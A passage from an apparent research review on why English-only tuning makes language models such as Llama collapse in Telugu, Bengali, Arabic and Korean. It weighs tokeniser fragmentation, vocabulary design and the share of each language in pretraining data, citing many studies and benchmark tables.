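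None of these teams compared a varied English dataset with a single-task one of the same size on the same model. The closest evidence is Llama 3.1's ratings in Arabic and Korean, which suggest that variety is not enough to prevent collapse. For those ratings, the model was tuned on English requests of all kinds, and it still collapsed. The narrowness of question-answering data may worsen the collapse on TyDiQA-GoldP, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

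## What does the tokeniser do to Arabic, Bengali, Telugu and Korean text?

The tokeniser, which is in place before any tuning starts, is another possible cause of the collapse. It cuts Telugu text into far more pieces than English text. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a popular guide, lists tokenisation as the reason that language models are bad at languages other than English. Researchers can easily measure how unevenly tokenisers split different languages, but showing that this hurts transfer is much harder.

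### How a tokeniser learns its vocabulary

Churchill and Skiena (2026) describe the usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. BPE starts from very small units and finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a training text. It adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, replaces the pair with that token throughout the text, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full.

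In the version that Llama 3 and Qwen use, the smallest units are the 256 possible bytes. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Bengali, Telugu or Korean character three. The Telugu name for Telugu, తెలుగు, has six characters, of which three start with the bytes E0 B0 and three with E0 B1.

Suppose the training text contains "the" 900 times and తెలుగు 100 times. The pairs t+h and h+e each occur 900 times, while E0+B0 and E0+B1 each occur 300 times. BPE therefore makes "th" and then "the" before it joins any Telugu bytes. If the vocabulary has room for only these two new tokens, "the" takes one token and తెలుగు takes 18. With room for four, తెలుగు takes 12. The imbalance is much worse in practice, because models like Llama 2 were trained on so little text in other languages.

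The original LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B use an older type of vocabulary, built up from characters rather than bytes. It also includes the 256 bytes, which the tokeniser uses to spell out any character the vocabulary lacks. This is called byte fallback. A byte-level vocabulary has the same effect without a special rule, because bytes stay separate until a merge joins them.

The languages' own names show how much this can cost:

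| Name | Characters | Bytes per character | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| العربية (Arabic) | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| বাংলা (Bengali) | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| తెలుగు (Telugu) | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 한국어 (Korean) | 3 | 3 | 9 |

(Vowel signs count as separate characters in Bengali and Telugu.)

A name takes at most one token per byte. If the vocabulary has each character but nothing longer, the name takes one token per character. A common word such as "English" is usually a single token.

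### Token counts for the same sentences

Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, counted tokens for 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. They used the tokeniser of the original LLaMA, which has 32,000 tokens, and that of Qwen2.5, which has about 152,000. The "× English" columns divide each count by the English one:

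| Language | LLaMA: tokens per sentence | × English | Share of LLaMA's tokens that are raw bytes | Qwen2.5: tokens per sentence | × English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 26.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 56.1 | 1.8 | 0% | 51.5 | 1.9 |
| Korean | 98.2 | 3.2 | 51% | 45.7 | 1.7 |
| Arabic | 106.2 | 3.5 | 0% | 44.2 | 1.7 |
| Bengali | 157.3 | 5.2 | 33% | 130.7 | 4.9 |
| Telugu | 311.8 | 10.2 | 90% | 182.4 | 6.9 |

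LLaMA uses 312 tokens per Telugu sentence, and about 281 of them are single bytes, so it spells out some 94 characters per sentence byte by byte. It never falls back to bytes in Arabic but still needs 3.5 times as many tokens as in English. Its vocabulary evidently has the Arabic letters but few longer pieces. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the example of مرحبا ("hello"), whose five letters become five tokens.

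Qwen2.5's larger vocabulary more than halves the token counts for Arabic and Korean. It reduces the Bengali count by only 17 per cent, and Telugu still takes almost seven times as many tokens as English. The size of a vocabulary therefore matters less than how it is divided among languages. Mistral 7B's vocabulary is the same size as LLaMA's, yet Mistral uses 35 per cent fewer tokens for Telugu. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi takes 4.43 times as many tokens as English with Qwen2.5, but only 1.79 times as many with Mistral-Nemo, whose vocabulary is smaller.

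Churchill and Skiena found that Llama 3's vocabulary is based on the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, with roughly 27,000 more tokens. With these additions, Hindi needs 2.56 times as many tokens as English, down from 4.83. Telugu stayed at 8.44 times, and Bengali only fell from 5.89 to 5.85. GPT-4o's tokeniser needs 1.96 times as many tokens for Telugu as for English and 1.72 times as many for Bengali. The multilingual encoder mBERT needs slightly more than GPT-4o, at 2.15 and 1.90 times, so multilingual encoders have an advantage over Llama here.

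A low token count can mean that the tokeniser is discarding text. T5, a sequence-to-sequence model trained mainly on English, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. Churchill and Skiena presume that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but their own breakdown lists only ten three-byte characters, and nearly all Chinese characters are three bytes long. T5 more likely replaces whole runs of unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" token, so their content is lost.

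Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that Shan, a language of Myanmar, can need up to 15 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokeniser (cited in Kim and Jung, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, 2026). Ahia and colleagues showed in the same year that users of some languages therefore pay more for commercial models, which charge by the token. Across 45 scripts compared on parallel text, tokeniser efficiency varies by a factor of 31.7. But script does not fully explain the differences between languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compared several languages with GPT-4o's tokeniser, and Yoruba needed the most tokens, although it uses Latin letters.

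Byte fallback has become rare in some recent models, but not all. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran web text through three current tokenisers. With Qwen3.8, bytes from split characters made up 1.6 per cent of the tokens in Bengali and 1.1 per cent in Telugu, compared with 46 per cent in both languages with MiniCPM5-2B, a small model.

### Longer inputs and longer answers

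Borchert and colleagues limited each example to 512 tokens, which could have contributed to the near-zero scores on TyDiQA-GoldP. With Llama 3's tokeniser, 512 tokens of Telugu hold about as much text as 61 tokens of English, and 512 tokens of Bengali about as much as 88. The limit may have cut the sentence containing the answer from many Telugu passages.

But this can't explain most of the collapse. The 512-token limit still applied when the team trained Llama further on translated data, and Llama's average then rose to 42.8. If Bengali and Telugu had stayed at zero, the other six languages would have needed to average 57, more than Llama scored in English. Scores in Indonesian and Finnish also collapsed, though the limit should hardly affect those languages.

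Answers that take more tokens are also more likely to fail exact match, because every token must be right. Suppose English tuning leaves a 2 per cent chance of a wrong token at each step, for example a switch to English. A four-token answer avoids such errors with probability 0.98⁴ = 0.92. A ten-character Telugu answer split into 30 single-byte tokens avoids them with probability 0.98³⁰ = 0.55. The real effect is probably smaller, because the second and third bytes of a character are easier to predict than the first. I know of no experiment that has measured it.

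### Split characters, rare tokens and missing overlap

When the tokeniser splits a character into bytes, the model has to combine them to recover the character. Every character in both বাংলা and తెలుగు begins with the byte E0, so that token alone is not enough to tell the two scripts apart. *How does a Language-Specific Tokenizer affect LLMs?* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tokens are hard to represent well because the same token is used for parts of words in many languages.

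Models seem to cope with split characters better than one might expect. Churchill and Skiena gave the small Llama 3.2 1B new single tokens for characters that its tokeniser splits, estimating the new tokens' vectors without training. For 12 low-resource languages, the model's final internal states were often similar with and without the new tokens, which suggests that it already treated the pieces roughly as whole characters.

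Another possible problem is that some tokens appear too rarely in training for a model to use them well. Zhang and colleagues checked this for byte tokens by measuring the vector that a model stores for each one. Training changes the length of these vectors, so a token that never appears in training keeps its starting length. In four current models, the only untouched bytes were the 13 that can't occur in valid UTF-8. If Qwen3.8 trained on 36 trillion tokens, as the earlier Qwen3 did, the median valid non-English byte appeared about 700 million times in its training data. Byte tokens therefore get plenty of training, though much of it comes from other languages.

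Telugu and English also share almost no tokens. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) argues that two languages with largely separate tokens can't easily share representations at the input layer. But shared tokens can't be necessary for transfer, because XLM-R has hardly any in common between English and Telugu and still scored 58 on Telugu questions after tuning on English.

### Experiments that change only the tokeniser

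To find out whether a better tokeniser makes a better multilingual model, several teams have trained models from scratch that differ in little else.

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how BPE chooses its merges. Before each merge, their method uses parallel sentences to find the language that the current vocabulary compresses worst, and merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. This cut inequality in token counts by up to 89 per cent, from 0.064 to 0.007 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that token counts are equal across languages.

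They then trained models of three billion weights with ordinary BPE and with a hybrid that uses the fair rule for half of the merges. These are the average accuracies on up to 12 multilingual tests:

| Language | Ordinary BPE | Fairer BPE (hybrid) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 38.2 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
| Bengali | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Telugu | 32.7 | 33.5 | 30.0 |
| Korean | 33.0 | 33.0 | 25.0 |

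All the differences are well within the standard errors of about three to five points. The models are also too weak for this test to be sensitive, since their Bengali scores are no better than guessing.

Kim and Jung changed the byte encoding. UTF-8 uses 8 of the 24 bits in a three-byte character as markers, while UTF-16 stores the same character in two bytes. Their tokeniser uses UTF-16 for these characters and UTF-8 for shorter ones. Before any merges, this reduces తెలుగు from 18 units to 12, বাংলা from 15 to 10 and 한국어 from 9 to 6, while العربية stays at 14. Language models trained with this tokeniser performed as well as those trained with ordinary byte-level BPE, but no better.

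Models that drop the vocabulary and process raw bytes would benefit more from this encoding, which shortens their inputs by 29 to 33 per cent in languages with mostly three-byte characters. Languages would still be unequal, because a byte-level model needs more tokens for any script that takes more bytes, as *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) points out. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model's knowledge isn't tied to its tokens. When they removed all of Qwen3.8-27B's tokens except the byte tokens and a few special symbols, the model lost almost nothing in English, and its Chinese recovered after a few hundred million bytes of further training.

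Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison, with 54 tokenisers and 123 models. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's training text made predictions worse in all 31 languages, with the largest effect in Chinese and the second largest in Korean. Training the tokeniser on English alone worsened predictions more than any other single change they tried.

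Giving extra vocabulary to the languages with the least data didn't help them, though. When the team gave these languages the largest shares of the tokeniser's training text, Tamil got the largest share and also the largest loss, 0.267 bits per byte. The loss was about half as large when the models saw each document only once. The team suspects there was too little Tamil text to train the added tokens. Rarely trained tokens may therefore be a bigger problem when a language has many tokens of its own than when the tokeniser falls back to bytes.

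### Better alignment without better transfer

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, came closest to testing the tokeniser's effect on transfer. They trained 39 models of one billion weights on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. All the tokenisers had 64,000 tokens, but some had to cover 419 languages and others only five or two, which left much more room for Arabic.

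A fairer tokeniser made the models represent a sentence and its translation more similarly in the early and middle layers, and share more factual knowledge across languages. Researchers switched off the neurons that supported a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other. For Arabic and English, the fairer tokeniser raised the damage in the other language from 10 per cent to 33 per cent of the damage in the first.

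Transfer did not improve. The team measured it by comparing a model trained on, say, Arabic alone with one that had seen the same amount of Arabic plus English:

transfer = (L_alone − L_with English) / L_alone

Here L is the error in predicting Arabic text, so positive transfer means the English helped. Averaged over the four languages, transfer from English was −0.19 per cent with the 419-language tokeniser and −0.65 per cent with the two-language ones, a difference well within the noise. French gained from English under every tokeniser, and Arabic and Chinese lost.

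This kind of transfer happens during pretraining, which differs from tuning a finished model on English questions. The team also trained each model only once and included no Bengali, Telugu or Korean. Still, the result resembles Liu and Niehues's finding that aligning Llama's middle layers made representations much closer but improved task scores only slightly.

### Adding vocabulary to a finished model

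Developers can also extend the vocabulary of an existing model and then train it further. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Beyond English*, tested this for Chinese, which LLaMA often spells out in bytes. They tuned several versions of the 7B model on 950,000 Chinese instructions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 3:

| Model | Further pretraining in Chinese | Vocabulary | Average rating | Accuracy |
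|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | original | 2.379 | 1.783 |
| LLaMA | 0.5 billion tokens | original | 2.399 | 1.812 |
| LLaMA | 0.5 billion tokens | extended | 2.279 | 1.591 |
| Chinese LLaMA | 30 billion tokens | extended | 2.406 | 1.808 |

With equal training, the extended vocabulary did worse. Zhao and colleagues also say that LLaMA with its original vocabulary clearly beats Chinese LLaMA, despite having 60 times less Chinese pretraining. This is true after tuning on 1,000 or 5,000 instructions, but the two perform equally well after 950,000. The new tokens start out untrained, so the experiment shows that tokens added late need a lot of training, not that LLaMA's original vocabulary was good for Chinese.

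Adding Korean vocabulary to a tokeniser has had mixed results. Seo and colleagues found that Llama 2's tokeniser split Korean sentences into an average of 325 tokens, almost half of them bytes. Adding Korean vocabulary reduced the average to 126. They then trained TinyLlama, a small model with the same tokeniser, on mostly Korean text with and without the extra vocabulary. The model with the original tokeniser predicted the next piece of a sentence more accurately, although its lead shrank as the pieces got longer. The extended model was less confident when it got a character or word wrong, which the team takes as a sign of stability.

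### Why did Gemma 2 collapse too?

Vocabulary size was not decisive. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama 3.1's 128,256, but it fell as far as Llama 3.1 on TyDiQA-GoldP after English tuning. XLM-R and mT5 kept most of their skill with about 250,000 tokens each, slightly fewer than Gemma 2.

A vocabulary's size is a poor guide to how much of it goes to Telugu, so Gemma's could still be a poor fit. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) compared larger versions of both models on a set of common words and found that Gemma 2 used fewer tokens per word, 1.41 against 1.80 in Mandarin and 1.62 against 2.12 in German. Those counts don't cover Telugu. *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs* (2024) found that Telugu was among the three most fragmented of ten languages in every model it compared.

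The scores contain one hint of a tokeniser effect. Gemma beat Llama only in Bengali (by about two points) and Telugu (by about six), the two languages that Llama's tokeniser splits most. Even if the tokeniser explains all of that lead, it accounts for very little of the gap to mT5, which is 41 points in Bengali and 67 in Telugu. Both models' scores also collapsed in Finnish, Indonesian and Swahili, which their tokenisers handle without falling back to bytes.

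The XQuAD results are even harder to blame on the tokeniser, because Llama 3.1's Arabic score collapsed after full fine-tuning on English but rose after LoRA, with the same tokeniser each time. At most, heavy splitting could make a language easier to damage. Von Rad and colleagues released checkpoints with fair and unfair tokenisers, so this could be tested directly for Arabic by tuning them on the same English questions and checking whether the models with unfair tokenisers lose more.

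## How much of the gap comes from the languages in the pretraining data?

Before anyone tunes a model, its developer chooses how much text in each language to pretrain it on. The developers of XLM-R and mT5 used about 100 languages and deliberately gave those with less text more than their natural share. Meta trained Llama mostly on English. If a model needs plenty of Telugu text in pretraining to carry a skill over from English to Telugu, this difference in pretraining data could explain much of the gap.

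### What developers have disclosed

Meta published language shares for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3. It ran a language classifier over Llama 2's training documents and listed the 27 languages that each make up more than 0.005 per cent of the data. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces the list. English accounts for 89.7 per cent, and the other 26 languages share about 2 per cent. The classifier couldn't assign the remaining 8.4 per cent to any language, and some of that is program code. *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?* (Richburg and Carpuat, 2024) gives 0.17 per cent for German, 0.13 for Russian and 0.06 for Korean. Arabic isn't on the list, so its share must be below 0.005 per cent, as *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) points out.

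A tiny share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so Korean's 0.06 per cent share came to roughly 1.2 billion tokens. Arabic made up fewer than 100 million.

About 8 per cent of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were non-English, according to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). Those tokens cover more than 30 languages, but Meta hasn't said how much there is of each. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimated from the tokeniser's merges that the text behind Llama 3's added vocabulary was 48.5 per cent non-English. That estimate is for the tokeniser's training text, which may differ from the model's. For example, the same method found far more books in the original LLaMA's tokeniser data than Meta reports in the pretraining data.

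No public breakdown of the pretraining data by language exists for Gemma 2 or Qwen3. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the language mix of open models by having each one generate 100,000 texts and identifying their languages. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched Meta's list fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.77 for the 7B model and 0.80 for the 13B. The method is less useful for rare languages, since a language with a share of 0.005 per cent would appear in about five of the 100,000 texts.

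Kew and colleagues name BLOOM and OLMo as exceptions to this secrecy, and the newer open model Apertus is another. *Apertus* (2025) lists the languages in FineWeb-2, the web collection that supplies the model's non-English text. Russian makes up 13.3 per cent of the documents, Chinese 12.7, Korean 1.27 and Arabic 1.26. The developers then kept only the best 10 or 33 per cent of documents in 20 large languages, including Arabic but not Korean, so the shares in the final training text differ.

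### How XLM-R and mT5 raise the share of small languages

A developer who samples web text at random gets mostly English. The developers of mT5 instead drew each training example from language L with probability

p(L) ∝ |L|^α

where |L| is the number of pages in that language. With α = 1, every language keeps its natural share. With α = 0, all languages get the same share. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, settled on α = 0.3, the value that XLM-R also uses.

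Their web corpus, mC4, has about 2,600 times as many English pages as Telugu ones. Raising that ratio to the power 0.3 gives about 11, so mT5 trained on only 11 times as much English as Telugu. These are the shares for the TyDiQA-GoldP languages:

| Language | Pages in mC4 (millions) | Natural share (%) | Share of mT5's training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,067 | 46 | 5.67 |
| Russian | 756 | 11 | 3.71 |
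| Indonesian | 70 | 1.1 | 1.80 |
| Arabic | 53 | 0.80 | 1.66 |
| Finnish | 27 | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| Korean | 16 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Bengali | 7.4 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Telugu | 1.2 | 0.018 | 0.52 |
| Swahili | 1.0 | 0.015 | 0.50 |

Rebalancing adds no new text. mT5 was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, of which 0.52 per cent, or 5.2 billion, were Telugu. Because mC4 contains only 1.3 billion tokens of Telugu, training went through the Telugu text about four times but covered only about 2 per cent of the English text.

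Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) began rebalancing XLM-R's training data when they collected it. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, they used one monthly web crawl for English and twelve for every other language, which gave them 55.6 billion tokens of English, 5.6 billion of Korean, 2.9 billion of Arabic, 525 million of Bengali and 249 million of Telugu.

Xue and colleagues also trained a version of mT5-Large with α = 0.7, which raises the ratio of English to Swahili from about 11 to 1 to about 280 to 1. After tuning on English, its XNLI score in Swahili fell from 75.4 to 70.6, while Russian rose from 81.5 to 82.8 and the average over all languages fell only from 81.1 to 80.7. Cutting Swahili's share relative to English by a factor of 25 therefore lowered its score by about five points, which is a real loss but not a collapse. However, XNLI is a labelling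 task, on which Llama doesn't collapse either.

### Does a broad mix cost too much?

One reason to concentrate on English is that languages share a model's limited capacity. Conneau and colleagues trained encoders of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages. Scores improved from 7 to 15 languages, especially in low-resource languages, but all scores fell as more languages were added. Average XNLI accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They call this the curse of multilinguality and found that the effect was weaker in larger models.

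Longpre and colleagues put numbers on the curse in a study of 774 training runs, with models of up to eight billion weights. For a model with N weights, trained on K languages with D tokens each, they fitted the prediction error as

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^a + B·K^ψ / D^b

Here L∞ is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The exponent φ was 0.11, so each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. But ψ was −0.04, so each language needs less text of its own when the model also trains on others. To go from K languages to 4K without losing quality in any, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 per cent less per language.

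By this estimate, a model of Llama's size has enough capacity for a broad mix of languages. Llama 3.1 8B has about 15 times as many weights as XLM-R Large, so if it is weak in Telugu, a shortage of Telugu text is a likelier reason than a shortage of capacity.

### Foreign text in "English" corpora

Pretraining corpora meant to be English-only can contain text in other languages. To build C4, the corpus behind the original T5, Google kept only pages that a classifier rated at least 99 per cent likely to be English. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) still found foreign text in it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a classifier over the lines of six English corpora and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. They put the non-English share at only 0.22 per cent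 of T5's training data and 0.78 per cent of the data used to train RoBERTa, an English encoder.

They also read 200 lines from each corpus that had been labeled non-English. Most were entirely in another language. Some put a phrase next to its translation, such as "大学 – college", which could help a model link the two languages directly. Others were mislabeled, including about a quarter of the lines from a corpus of stories, which were English dialogue.

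The stray non-English text in the pretraining data appears to affect how well English models handle other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested the models on part-of-speech tagging in other languages. With its weights frozen, the large RoBERTa tended to do better in languages it had seen more of, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Grammatical similarity to English was a weaker predictor, at about 0.30. These correlations don't establish cause, and nobody has retrained the models on text that is certainly all English, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer consider nearly impossible at this scale.

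Languages in Latin script gain more from this accidental exposure, partly because BERT and T5 replace many characters from other scripts with an "unknown" token, so stray text in those scripts is partly wasted. Developers' choices also contribute. For the original LLaMA, Meta used Wikipedia articles in 20 languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic letters. *MEXA* suggests that Llama 2's developers may also have deliberately made other scripts less prominent.

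A shared script may help even when the amount of text is equal. Longpre and colleagues trained models on two languages at once, half the text in each, and counted the tokens σ needed to predict one of them as well as a model trained on d = 42 billion tokens of that language alone:

transfer score = (2d − σ) / d

If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the model needs 2d tokens, because only half are in the language being tested, and the score is 0. The average was −0.23 for pairs with a shared script and −0.39 for other pairs, so the second language hurt on average, but less when it used the same script. The team thinks a main reason is that languages with the same script share pieces of words. A shared language family also helped, though less. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

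### Breadth against size on Belebele

In *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared English-centred and multilingual models on the same 900 questions in 122 language varieties. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. They tuned the encoder models on English multiple-choice questions and gave the Llama models five English examples in the prompt.

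| Model | Weights | English | Average of other languages | Varieties with a score of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7 billion | 37.3 | 27.6 | 0% |
| Llama 1 | 13 billion | 53.3 | 30.2 | 1% |
| Llama 1 | 30 billion | 73.1 | 35.9 | 18% |
| Llama 1 | 65 billion | 82.5 | 40.5 | 25% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 90.9 | 47.7 | 39% |
| XLM-R Large | 550 million | 76.2 | 53.8 | 65% |
| XLM-V (XLM-R with a larger vocabulary) | 1.2 billion | 76.2 | 54.9 | 70% |

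Llama 2 70B is far better than XLM-R in English and other large languages, but XLM-R gives usable results in many more languages with less than a hundredth of the weights. Bandarkar and colleagues associate this wider coverage with balanced pretraining data and large vocabularies. The comparison is uneven because XLM-R and the other encoders were trained for the task, while the Llama models were only prompted.

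Only the 30B and 65B versions of Llama 1 did clearly better than guessing in Japanese and Greek, which Meta hadn't listed among the training languages. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that generalising from English to distant languages takes more parameters. They may be right, but the smallest Llama 1 was only 12 points above guessing in English, so it had little skill to carry over. The two larger models were also trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, so their data probably contained more stray Greek and Japanese. This size threshold applies to Llama 1 but not to decoder-only models in general, since Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 60.5 on XQuAD's Greek questions without any tuning.

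### Russian and Persian against Swati and Bambara

*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* includes Belebele scores for Llama 3.1 8B before and after LoRA tuning on 67,500 English multiple-choice questions. The scores cover languages that share a script but have very different amounts of text, which helps separate the effect of script from the effect of the amount of text. The page counts below come from mC4, which has no category for Swati or Bambara, and are only a rough guide to Llama's pretraining data.

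| Language | Script | Pages in mC4 (millions) | Untuned | After English LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Cyrillic | 756 | 50.4 | 81.0 |
| Western Persian | Arabic | 54 | 47.5 | 72.9 |
| Slovak | Latin | 18 | 46.5 | 73.8 |
| North Azerbaijani | Latin | 5.3 | 39.9 | 58.4 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 3.5 | 36.9 | 52.3 |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | 3.4 | 48.7 | 71.7 |
| Kyrgyz | Cyrillic | 1.0 | 37.2 | 52.9 |
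| Burmese | Burmese | 0.8 | 30.9 | 36.2 |
| Sundanese | Latin | 0.3 | 35.3 | 47.1 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.2 | 30.5 | 34.7 |
| Swati | Latin | – | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| Bambara | Latin | – | 28.4 | 34.3 |

Swati and Bambara use the same alphabet as English, but Llama scores only nine points above guessing in both. It scores more than twice as high in Russian and Persian, which use other scripts. The amount of text in each language predicts the scores well. Across the 15 languages that appear in both this experiment and mC4, the rank correlation between page count and score after tuning is 0.88.

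The amount of text doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Serbian and Tamil have almost the same number of pages, but Serbian scores 19 points higher. Serbian is closely related to languages with a lot of text, such as Russian, while Tamil's relatives, such as Malayalam and Kannada, have little. Llama's tokeniser also tends to cut South Indian scripts into many pieces, so we can't tell from this pair whether related languages or tokenisation matters more. Sundanese, which is related to Indonesian, does better than Amharic with about as little text, but a shared alphabet may also help.

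The scores before tuning already follow much the same order. English tuning added 31 points in Russian and 25 in Persian, but only 4 in Swati and 6 in Bambara. Snegha and colleagues found that prefix tuning didn't fix the low scores in Swati or Bambara either. Learning the task from English helped where the model already understood the language. But among the 22 non-English languages, only Shan lost points. A shortage of text can therefore explain why Llama can't answer questions in Swati, but not why its F1 in Arabic dropped from 59 to 14 after full fine-tuning on SQuAD, since the untuned model evidently knew enough Arabic.

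### Newer models and simple questions

Even larger and newer models perform better in some languages than in others. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 forty short questions in 12 languages. One question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". Native speakers were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The models scored 91 to 94 per cent in Spanish and 75 to 91 in English, but only 63 to 72 in Greek and 51 to 59 in Japanese.

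The number of speakers of a language had a much stronger positive effect on accuracy in non-Latin scripts than in Latin ones. Moskvina and colleagues take this to mean that languages in non-Latin scripts need much more training data to reach the same accuracy. The evidence for that is thin, because only five of the languages use non-Latin scripts and the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a language has. Japanese has more documents in FineWeb-2 than French, yet every model scored lowest in Japanese. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90 per cent in Russian and 75 per cent in English. None of these models had English-only tuning, so the differences must come from pretraining, multilingual tuning or the tokeniser.

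### Data or architecture?

XLM-R, mT5 and Llama differ in several ways at once:

| | XLM-R Large | mT5-XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | encoder | sequence-to-sequence | decoder-only |
| Pretraining task | fill in masked words | fill in missing stretches | predict the next token |
| Weights | 550 million | 3.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | about 6 trillion | about 1 trillion | about 15 trillion |
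| Language mix | 100 languages, rebalanced | 101 languages, 6% English | about 8% non-English |

Only 8 per cent of Llama 3.1's 15 trillion pretraining tokens are non-English, but that is still 1.2 trillion tokens, more than mT5's entire pretraining. If Meta's non-English text is divided among languages as mC4's is, Llama trained on about 240 billion tokens of Russian to mT5's 37 billion, 23 billion of Indonesian to 18 billion, and 19 billion of Arabic to 17 billion. mT5 would be far ahead only in the smallest languages, such as Telugu, with 5 billion tokens to Llama's 0.4 billion. Meta's actual division may be quite different. But unless it is, a lack of text can't explain why Llama got only 1.6 per cent of the Indonesian questions in TyDiQA-GoldP exactly right. If the pretraining data caused that low score, the dominance of English is a more likely reason than a shortage of Indonesian.

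The effect of the data is easier to see between models of the same kind. RoBERTa and XLM-R are both encoders with nearly the same design, but RoBERTa was trained on nominally English text and XLM-R on text in 100 languages. In Blevins and Zettlemoyer's tagging tests, RoBERTa averaged 12.5 points below XLM-R with frozen weights. After both were tuned on tagging in languages other than English, the gap shrank to 2.65 points.

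Among decoder-only models, the best comparison is between the smaller Aya 23 model and Llama 3.1 8B in the experiments of Shimabucoro and colleagues. After the same English-only instruction tuning, the two were nearly level in English, but Aya's ratings in Korean and Arabic were more than twice as high as Llama's. Decoder-only models can therefore keep writing other languages after English tuning. Multilingual pretraining is the obvious reason, although the two models have different developers and tokenisers. (The first Aya model is no help here, because it was an instruction-tuned mT5, as *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) notes.)

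BLOOM, which also had broad pretraining, provides similar evidence. Its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ, lost little in Bengali and Telugu after tuning on 103 English questions. On Belebele, BLOOMZ 7B averaged 42.9 outside English, against 34.1 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. But BLOOMZ's developers had tuned it to translate the passages that Belebele reuses, so Bandarkar and colleagues leave it out of their analysis. The evidence from XGLM, a multilingual decoder-only model from Meta, is even weaker. Snegha and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which soft prompts sometimes beat fine-tuning on XGLM, particularly in low-resource languages.

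Changing the data of a single model is a cleaner test, and the Tower models come close to one. They are versions of Llama 2 that were pretrained further on text in several languages, a third of it translated sentence pairs, and then tuned on translation. Richburg and Carpuat found that Llama 2 often translated into the wrong language. The added training largely fixed this in the languages it covered. More than 90 per cent of translations into Korean came out in Korean, but only about 40 per cent of those into Icelandic, which the training didn't cover, came out in Icelandic. The architecture stayed the same, so the wrong-language answers came from the training. But the translation data may have helped as much as the extra text.

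The mT5 results also show that having to write out the answer, instead of marking it in the passage, is not enough to cause a collapse. Xue and colleagues had mT5 write out every answer, and after tuning on English only, mT5-XL still got exact-match scores of 65.5 in Arabic, 60.5 in Korean and 55.8 in Telugu on TyDiQA-GoldP.

A balanced mix of pretraining languages doesn't fully protect a model either. After tuning on English, every size of mT5 sometimes slipped into English on XQuAD, and the smaller versions did so most. In one case the Russian word "хлоропласт" (chloroplast) came out as "chlorопласт". Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing the multilingual pretraining task back in during tuning, at a ratio of 1 to 100, with the languages in nearly equal shares. In the two smallest models, this cut the share of answers that didn't appear in the passage by more than 70 per cent.

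## Does the script itself matter, apart from the language and the amount of data?

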